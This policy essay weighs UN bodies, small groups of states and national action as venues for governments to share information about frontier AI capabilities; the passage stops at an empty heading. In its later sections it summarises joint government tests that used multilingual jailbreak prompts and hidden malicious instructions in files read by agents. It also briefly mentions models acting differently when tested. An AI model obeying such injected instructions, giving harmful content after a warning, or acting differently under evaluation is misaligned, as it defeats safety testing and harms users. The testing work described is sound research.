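# Where states should exchange information about AI capabilities and their uncertainty: the United Nations, small groups or national action

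## What governments could tell each other about AI, and where

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those their developers have not released. Governments already make decisions that depend on what these systems can do, such as which rules to pass, which computer chips to allow to be exported, and how urgently to repair weak networks. Much of the evidence for these decisions is held by private companies or in other countries. Evidence of what an AI system, company or country can do, or will soon be able to do, is called capability information. Governments could pool it, trade it or keep it to themselves. Officials and scholars disagree about the right venue for it, meaning the body, group or procedure through which governments exchange information.

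In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the technology's opportunities and risks. They reasoned that capabilities developed in one state will affect all the others, so national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within a state's own borders. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts sharing information about AI capabilities first among four functions of global governance, and predicts several overlapping institutions rather than a single one.

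So far that prediction has held. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 nations agreed to commission an expert review of the science. A network of government testing institutes followed a year later. According to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026), the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises the press release for the panel's first report, which described governments making consequential decisions on rapidly changing and often conflicting evidence.

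### Why the information is scarce

Few organisations produce information about what AI models can do. Companies built 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Institutions in the United States produced 59 of these models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15 per cent. A ministry in Lima or Vienna that wants to know what a new model can do has to ask a foreign firm. The US government can at least apply its laws to firms in the United States. Yet the Scientific Panel found that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies largely design the safety tests themselves.

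Outsiders cannot try the strongest systems. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A result from one of these models was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for over 150 years.

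Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all probe a model once a company releases it, but they cannot probe one that is used only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot reliably establish for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. In nuclear power, by contrast, US government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists disclosures to narrow this gap, some for the public and some for regulators only. The gap could also widen. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected AI companies to keep models that can carry out AI research internal, and only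 a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, though the participants know the field.

Better access would not end disagreement among experts about what a test result implies. One reason is statistical uncertainty. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. The Scientific Panel also notes that a model may have memorised the answers during training, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

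Two careful experts can also accept the same test score and draw opposite conclusions about the real-world risk of a pandemic. The Scientific Panel reports that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the actual extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

### Five kinds of information

"Sharing information about AI" can mean sharing any of five kinds of information, which differ in who holds them and in the harm a leak would do.

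Syntheses of published science, such as the Scientific Panel's report of July 2026, collect evidence and describe its limits. Anyone with enough expert time can produce one, and sharing it does almost no harm because the underlying studies are already public. One weakness is politicisation, which Ho and colleagues expected to be a problem for their proposed commission. Another is timing, since the Scientific Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which proof may arrive too late to act on. Syntheses also lack any information that companies don't publish.

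Governments could also share evaluation methods. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and its methods include the tasks, the software and the scoring rules. One example is the best-practice guide that the network of government testing institutes completed in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers, among other things, how to keep results comparable and how to draw out a model's full ability. Developers, government institutes and independent testers all have such methods.

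General standards are safer to share than detailed methods. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the information held by the British and American AI safety institutes by the risk of sharing it with their foreign counterparts. She classed evaluation standards and testing software as "no brainers", but put step-by-step methods for eliciting dangerous abilities in a "gray area" because a leak could help someone misuse a model. According to the Canadian guidance, published test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test. Evaluators therefore have secrets to protect, as developers do, which is a central point of *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

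Sharing test results on particular models carries more risk. Suppose a government institute tests a new model on cyberattack tasks before its release. The developer has the results, as does any institute it has given access. Thurnherr classes results from before release as "high trust" information, which the institutes should by default keep from the wider network, though they might share it with a close ally. After release, the results move to the gray area. Competitors or hostile actors could learn from a leak which lines of research work, and a developer whose secrets spread may stop cooperating where the law doesn't require cooperation.

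Her scheme is one author's judgement, made in March 2025 from the standpoint of two institutes, and she expected it to need frequent revision. But others have reached a similar design from different starting points. The Canadian guidance distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, divides results on biological risk into those for the public, those for trusted expert networks and those that should stay private.

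An incident report is a notice to an authority or to other parties that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. An account of the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would qualify because Mills attributes the intrusion to unreleased AI models. The developer or the victim usually has the details first. Regulators may then learn them through legally required reports, due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York under the statutes that Kwon and Casper compare. The harm from disclosure depends on the detail shared. Sharing an agreed definition of "incident" harms nobody, but Thurnherr warns that full reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could reveal weaknesses and raise the risk of model theft.

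The remaining kind of information is facts about a state's own programmes and computing power, such as the number of advanced chips in its defence ministry's data centres. Only the state knows these facts for certain, and everyone else has to estimate. The figures of 75 and 15 per cent quoted earlier cover the largest known clusters, so they leave out secret ones. Sharing this information could do strategic harm, because a state that reveals a lead may provoke a rival to hurry, and one that reveals a lag may invite pressure. The Scientific Panel cannot ask about the military part, because its founding resolution limits it to the non-military domain.

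### Three kinds of uncertainty

A government that says it is uncertain about AI may mean any of three things, and more information does not help equally with each.

A government may not know what AI systems can do now. This is the easiest kind of uncertainty to reduce, because someone can usually run a test, and for many models someone already has. The obstacles are getting access and interpreting the results.

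A government may also not know how fast AI systems will improve. Nobody does, including the developers. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, a doubling time of four months multiplies the length of the task by 64, and one of seven months by about 11. Governments can't get the answer from each other, but they can pool forecasts and the data behind them, which would at least show where the forecasts differ.

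Judging how far a rival has come is a different problem, because the rival knows the answer and has reasons to hide or exaggerate it. Published models and known computing clusters give some indication, but they reveal less as companies keep more of their best systems internal, and reading the scientific literature will not fill that gap. A government could have excellent tests of its own country's models and still be badly wrong about a rival's progress.

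### Four kinds of venue

Governments can share information with each other through four kinds of venue. In a national venue, a state tests models or requires disclosure at home, then publishes what it chooses. *International AI Institutions*, a review of the proposals, describes a related strategy in which states rely on domestic rules that also have effects abroad, instead of creating new international bodies. A bilateral venue joins two governments. The British and American governments created one in April 2024, when they signed a memorandum on joint testing of AI models. A minilateral group is a small set of states chosen for their capability, trust or shared interest. A universal body is open to every state.

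The table lists the main examples as of the end of 2026. It lists the European Union's law as national because the EU applies it within its own jurisdiction.

| Venue | Kind | Membership | Founded | Information handled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | National | 27 EU states | August 2025 (rules in force) | Model reports, incident reports | Kwon and Casper |
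| California's SB 53 | National | One US state | September 2025 | Confidential risk summaries, incident reports | Kwon and Casper |
| New York's RAISE Act | National | One US state | December 2025 | Confidential risk summaries, incident reports | Kwon and Casper |
| UK–US memorandum | Bilateral | Two states | April 2024 | Evaluation methods, test results | The two governments |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Evaluation Network) | Minilateral | Nine countries and the EU | November 2024 | Evaluation methods | UK AISI |
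| International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) | Broad minilateral | Advisers from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | November 2023 (commission) | Syntheses of published science | Carnegie Endowment |
| Scientific Panel | Universal | 40 experts from all UN regions | August 2025 | Syntheses of published science | Onmanorama |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Universal | All UN member states | July 2026 (first meeting) | Political discussion of the syntheses | Scientific Panel |

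The Evaluation Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), describes the network's work as strengthening the science that underpins evaluations. The Safety Report falls between the categories because its advisory panel, which the UK government describes, is far larger than a small group of allies but does not include every state.

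Going down the table, membership grows and the information shared becomes less sensitive. The universal venues handle material that is already public. Two close allies share results on particular models, and incident reports go to domestic regulators, which have no duty to tell anyone abroad. No venue in the table is meant to receive facts about a state's own military programmes. The Scientific Panel's second thematic brief fits the pattern. It advised countries on how to benefit from AI without building frontier models, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported in November.

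The dispute is over whether this division of labour is sensible or a failure. The Scientific Panel calls the existing international forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and names a UN platform as one promising addition. Its description is fair, though the Panel is itself a UN body.

### Three positions and four questions

There are three views on where states should exchange information about AI capabilities. The first is that a universal body should be the main venue, because every state bears the risks and most have no other way to learn about them. The second is that small groups are better, because states will share sensitive findings only with partners they trust and that have the skill to use them. The third is that national testing and publication are enough and no new international body is necessary.

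People who hold these views mostly agree that syntheses should be public. They disagree about more sensitive kinds of information, mainly because they answer several questions differently. One is whether telling a rival what one's systems can do lowers or raises the risk of a reckless race. Another is whether a single body can be inclusive, fast and well informed at once, or must give up one of these. A third is which venue gets the warning to the others who need it when an AI system causes an accident.

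The last question is whether the United States and China need a venue that includes both. The two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. Two scientists from each country sit on the Scientific Panel, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the Evaluation Network has no Chinese member.

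## The case for one body open to every state

Supporters of a universal body argue first that AI can harm countries that have no control over its developers. An AI agent built in California could break into a bank in Barbados, and the Barbadian government would have no authority over the developer and would not know in advance what the agent could do. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News, 2026). Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, similarly quotes Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, as saying that "not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own." Guterres runs the UN and Ressa helps to lead one of its bodies, so neither is neutral about which venue states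 should use.

National testing does little for a country that has no developers to regulate and nobody to run the tests. According to the Scientific Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Panel also cites the UN's trade and development agency, which counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Small groups of capable states help these countries only if the members choose to share what they learn. A universal body is the only venue where a government without a frontier company, a testing institute or powerful allies can expect the same information as every other government.

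A body open to every state could also help governments negotiate safeguards. They first have to agree on some facts, and each will distrust a summary written by another's experts. The facts therefore have to come from a source that all of them accept, which in practice means one they helped to set up. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who is the Panel's other co-chair, told Kawamori, "To act effectively, global policymakers must understand these systems." Diplomats and experts who met in New York in February 2026 named the lack of shared definitions of "harm", safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap, according to the summary in the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

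States excluded from a small group may also refuse to believe its findings. A country that hears about frontier AI only from the firms that sell it, or from the governments that host those firms, has reason to wonder whose interest a warning serves. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to "share perspective in the rules that affect them", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. The evidence for this part of the case is thin, because the UN's AI bodies are too new for anyone to know whether having a seat makes a government more willing to accept a finding it dislikes.

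### The Commission on Frontier AI

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel and the bodies that assess biodiversity and the ozone layer. Bengio was a co-author, and several of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They observed that even experts disagreed deeply about advanced AI, including about whether it could cause human extinction. They also argued that some dangers might call for international action before any harm occurred, and that governments could hardly prepare without a widely accepted account of where the technology was heading. The commission, an internationally representative group of experts, would write that account.

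Ho and colleagues acknowledged obstacles to the commission. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the latest climate assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Climate science is also an established discipline, which gives experts some protection from the political interests of the governments that nominate them. Ho and colleagues saw no such protection in AI. They suggested that the commission hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a founding document to define common terms.

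They thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a scientific consensus, and wondered whether less formal advisory panels would keep up better. In their design, the commission would interpret evidence and have no inspectors, while a separate organisation would set standards and carry out any compliance checks.

### How the Scientific Panel works

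The UN body that followed resembles this design. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and settled the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Under the resolution, the Panel is to produce scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must publish one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and it may add thematic briefs. Its co-chairs also report to the Assembly in a discussion up to twice a year.

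The 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General had to publish an open call with criteria and then recommend a list that balanced expertise, region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. One co-chair, Bengio, comes from a developed country and the other, Ressa, from a developing one, as the rules require.

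More than 2,600 people were candidates, or about 65 for each place. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's office for digital technologies and UNESCO had reviewed them independently. Participants at the February meeting that the UN Foundation summarised noted that nearly half of the members came from developing regions.

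The resolution requires the secretariat to work within existing UN resources, and the Panel otherwise depends on voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. The resolution doesn't oblige governments or companies to give the Panel any information. The Panel's future isn't secure either, since the Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027.

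### The vote on its members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have forced one, since it did so on an unrelated text at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, called the full inclusion of developing countries "key". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, expected the new bodies to build shared knowledge and thought this would benefit developing countries in particular.

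By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When the 40 names came before the Assembly, the US delegation asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

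The US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the United States also would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and it considered the choice of members "non-transparent". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom its delegate accused of close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

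The Panel has no power to regulate, so the American fear that the UN would "regulate or stifle" the technology doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to some of what Guterres proposed later in the year. The complaint about selection is stronger. The criteria were public, but the Secretary-General drew up the list and the Assembly voted on it as a whole, so a state that objected to one member, as Ukraine did, could only accept or reject all 40, or abstain.

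The result was both impressive and awkward for a body whose main asset is general acceptance. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, but the United States, whose institutions produced more than half of the notable AI models of 2025, voted against.

### What the Panel has reported

The preliminary report of July 2026 covers topics from farming to children's rights. Only part of it concerns what frontier AI can do, and that part relies largely on public test results. The table shows some of the best scores in the report.

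| Test | What it measures | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at doctoral level | 36% (2023) | About 95% (2026) |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% (January 2025) | 88% (2026) |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws in real software | 22.6% (2025) | 83.1% (2026) |

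The Panel also reproduces an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 such tests. The leading models gained 8.1 points a year on it before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. The Panel cautions that once models get nearly everything right on a test, its scores no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. It also cites a test of AI research engineering in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. It describes such results as a lower bound, because models have improved since.

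The report is more original where the evidence conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel infers that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and says research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about employment.

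Forecasts of economic growth are even further apart. Cautious estimates are that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. Others are that it will raise total output by 5 to 7 per cent over the same period, and in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold. A finance minister who reads this range of forecasts will learn which confident predictions to distrust, though not what will happen.

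Other gaps concern governments' own work. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to company codes, but found little evidence of how well any of them work. It also lacks standard measurements of the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. Studies of how AI affects individuals offer snapshots, such as documented harms, but can't show how the effects build up over time.

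In November 2026 the Panel published a thematic brief on capacity-building, which means developing the skills, data and institutions that a country needs to use and oversee AI. According to Xinhua, the brief describes three routes: using existing systems, adapting open models (those anyone can download), or building one's own. The Panel found that data and its governance receive the least investment, although data has the highest reuse value. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

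UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around the safety protections more easily in some of them. This is the brief's most relevant finding for the exchange of information. It recommends test sets developed with native speakers. The preliminary report gives an example of an error such tests could catch. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

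The case for a universal body is stronger because some information about AI capabilities can come only from countries that build no frontier AI. A health ministry in Asmara with a few trained testers, for example, could find failures in the local language that a laboratory in San Francisco would miss, and other governments whose citizens speak that language would want to know about them. Supporters of a universal body seldom make this argument, and usually describe poorer countries as recipients of information.

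### Geneva and Bridgetown

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss the Panel's findings. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to a United Nations media advisory (2026), its four themes were AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights, and contributors had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions.

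Guterres told the delegates that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table". In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge for AI companies and promised recommendations for a global fund that would pay for skills, data and computing power.

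Guterres later counted 111 countries at the Dialogue that had not joined a discussion of AI before. By this he probably meant international meetings devoted to AI, since the whole Assembly had adopted the resolution that created the Dialogue. If so, his figure is close to the trade agency's count of 118 absent countries, and the Dialogue reached most of them.

Getting states to attend a Dialogue is easier than getting them to exchange information there. Two days of speeches leave no time to examine a test result, and the formal outcome of each Dialogue is a summary by its co-chairs. For the next one, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs have a harder task. They must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy.

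At the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in 2026, 135 of them raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to 谭's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026).

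At its close, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported by Al Jazeera and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that lack the means to put these into practice would get help. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

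The framework would go far beyond the Panel, which handles syntheses of published science. It would also cover evaluation methods, incident reports and perhaps test results on particular models. Mottley wanted buyers to have power as well as information. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and argued that it should be a condition of sale. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have some computing power.

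The call commits no government to anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he won't be there to press for the framework when the deadline arrives. The timing may still be realistic, because governments can discuss the framework within the year at the consultations planned for the New York Dialogue.

### A panel that cannot demand information

Critics who accept all of this can still doubt that a universal body would give governments the information they most need. The Panel cannot compel anyone to disclose unpublished information. It may consult outside experts informally, which lets developers volunteer material. But its reports are public, so developers have little reason to offer anything they would not publish anyway. If the most important facts about frontier AI are in companies' internal test results, the Panel is unlikely to obtain them, and all 193 member states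 will have equal access only to less important information.

The Panel's coverage of cyberattacks shows how far this is true. In April 2026 Anthropic and its partners began using an unreleased model called Mythos to find weaknesses in widely used software. The preliminary report describes results of this kind of work in some detail. One model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Firefox browser received 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025.

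The Panel cites Anthropic's own announcement for the April initiative and reports no independent test of the model. The developers had restricted access to selected organisations, so most governments could read about the danger but not measure it. If Anthropic had kept the work secret, the Panel would have had nothing to summarise. The Panel's list of example gaps in the evidence doesn't mention companies' unreleased models.

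Defenders of the Panel reply that a shared reading of public evidence is valuable. Governments could have avoided many of their mistakes about AI by using published sources, if they had had the staff to find, compare and judge them. The Firefox figures were public, but a ministry without software specialists would not have known whether 423 fixes was a lot. At the report's launch, Guterres said that the assessment would go to every government that morning and that "we can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

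Experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, among others, broadly agreed on a text stating that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. A diplomat can quote that sentence to almost any counterpart without first defending its source. The same sentence from a company or a national institute would carry less weight abroad, however good the science.

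The strength of the reply depends on the decision. A health ministry deciding whether clinics may use a chatbot will usually need only published evidence and some local tests, and the Panel can help with both. A central bank deciding how quickly to repair its networks needs to know what the next models will be able to do, and only their developers may be able to tell it. The Panel is least useful to a government worried about a rival's progress.

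Supporters can answer that mandates tend to expand, and that the transparency and independent evaluation in Guterres's framework would provide the access that is now missing. This would require the consent of the states where AI developers are based. The United States, which has the largest group of developers, voted against appointing even a panel that only reviews published research.

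## The case for small groups of states

The United States voted against the Scientific Panel, yet it belongs to the Evaluation Network of government testing institutes. People who favour small groups consider these positions consistent. They argue that a government will share valuable information with a few partners it has chosen, but not with all 192 other UN members. Their argument is based on a theory of cooperation much older than frontier AI.

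### Why numbers matter

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why groups so often fail to provide goods that benefit all their members whether or not they paid, such as a lighthouse. A member will pay for such a good alone only if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost, or F × V > C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, F is the fraction of that value the member receives, and C is the cost.

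Suppose a shared testing service costs 10 and is worth 100 in total. If five states benefit equally, each gains 20, so any one of them would rather pay the whole bill than go without. If 100 states benefit equally, each gains 1 and none pays, although together they would gain 90 after costs. Olson added that members of a small group notice when one stops contributing. He also expected the largest member to pay more than its share, because it has the most to lose if the good disappears.

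In *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), the political scientist Miles Kahler accepted that large groups find it harder to cooperate, but argued that well-designed institutions can overcome the difficulty. In his account, bodies with many members often worked after 1945 because a few great powers within them settled the main questions among themselves. A small group and a universal body may therefore depend on each other.

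Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, popularised the word "minilateralism" in a 2009 article of that name. Frustrated by stalled global talks on trade and climate, he advised governments to gather the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he suggested about 20, which together produced roughly three-quarters of emissions. This reasoning is a problem for the Evaluation Network, because the smallest useful group on frontier AI would have to include China, which is not a member.

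*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that an organisation will cooperate more deeply if the keenest states found it and admit others later than if everyone joins at the start. A simplified example shows why. Seven states have to decide how much each must disclose, on a scale of 1 to 10, and their preferred levels are 10, 9, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all seven write the rules and settle on the middle preference, the required level is 4. If the three keenest states start alone, it is 9. If they then admit the states that prefer 4 and 3, it falls only to 8.

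Admitting the last two as well would bring it back to 4. The founders therefore gain in the long run only if they wait to admit newcomers until those states' views have changed, or if the group's rules make it hard to loosen agreed terms.

### Applying the theory to information

A small group of states can keep information about AI capabilities from outsiders, so it can reward members who contribute with access to what the others know. Each new member also adds a risk, because the group cannot take back a secret once it has shared it.

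The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of members. If every member has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a given document in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 2 per cent for two members, just under 10 per cent for ten and 86 per cent for 193. Real risks are neither equal nor independent, and one ministry with poor network security may add more risk than a dozen careful ones, but that is also a reason to choose members carefully. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists the risk of leaks among the trade-offs of letting more countries join, along with the newcomers' probable lack of expertise.

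Expertise matters because a test result is hard to use without knowing how the testers obtained it. Specialists who do similar work can share code and find errors in a result, while a diplomat who receives only the score has to take it on trust.

Small groups can also start sooner. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form the Evaluation Network, and three of its institutes had finished a joint test by November. The General Assembly took 17 months, from September 2024 to February 2026, to decide on the Scientific Panel and appoint its members. This comparison slightly favours the Network, which skipped most of the work of deciding how it would be governed. Adan, Guest and Araujo found no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions when the Network launched, and thought it was more a gathering of institutes than an organisation.

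### The Evaluation Network

In the mission statement it adopted in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members' institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A year later, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and presents better measurement as a way to build the public trust that adoption depends on. Politics probably played a part, since Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that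 year.

The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same meeting. The role gives it no authority over the other members and in practice meant leading the work on the best-practice guide of July 2026.

In that guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the members advise independent testers, particularly new ones, who use existing tests that software can mark. They recommend deciding what question a test should answer before running it, and checking a sample of the software's marks against human judgement. They also say that testers should mark every model in the same way but may have to give each model different instructions, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model can do.

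The guide doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret a result. It also omits the evaluations that would matter most to a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools), and studies of whether a model makes a person better at something dangerous. UK AISI expects agents to come next. The ten members took 20 months from their founding to agree on the easiest part of the subject, so the case that small groups agree faster is stronger for joint experiments than for joint texts.

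### Three joint tests

The members' three published exercises best show what a small group can do. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public sets of questions. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), these covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general ability in 14 languages. The teams knew that at least the first two sets were probably too easy for leading models, but they wanted to compare procedures, which did not require hard questions.

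On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how long a reply it allowed. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2. In reading comprehension, the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, whose team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The three governments would have formed different views of the same model if each institute had only briefed its own minister.

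Singapore led the second exercise, which the members presented in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers checked the answers.

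Safeguards were usually a little weaker in the other languages than in English, though the results were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automated marker that looks for a warning could miss such answers, which is a practical reason to include a Kiswahili or Malay speaker in the group. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few people to check each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

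The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents. In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages (*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. A further set used requests so vague that the agent could cause harm by accident.

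One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These low pass rates reflect both unsafe behaviour and incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not complete one. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed for these reasons. The AI models used as automatic judges disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

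Britain led separate tests on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 security puzzles under varying conditions. The choice of puzzle set affected the models' success far more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce while working on a puzzle, from 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) to 5 million, hardly improved its success. That result is useful to an institute with a tight budget, but models have improved so much since 2025 that it may no longer hold.

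### Mostly methods, so far

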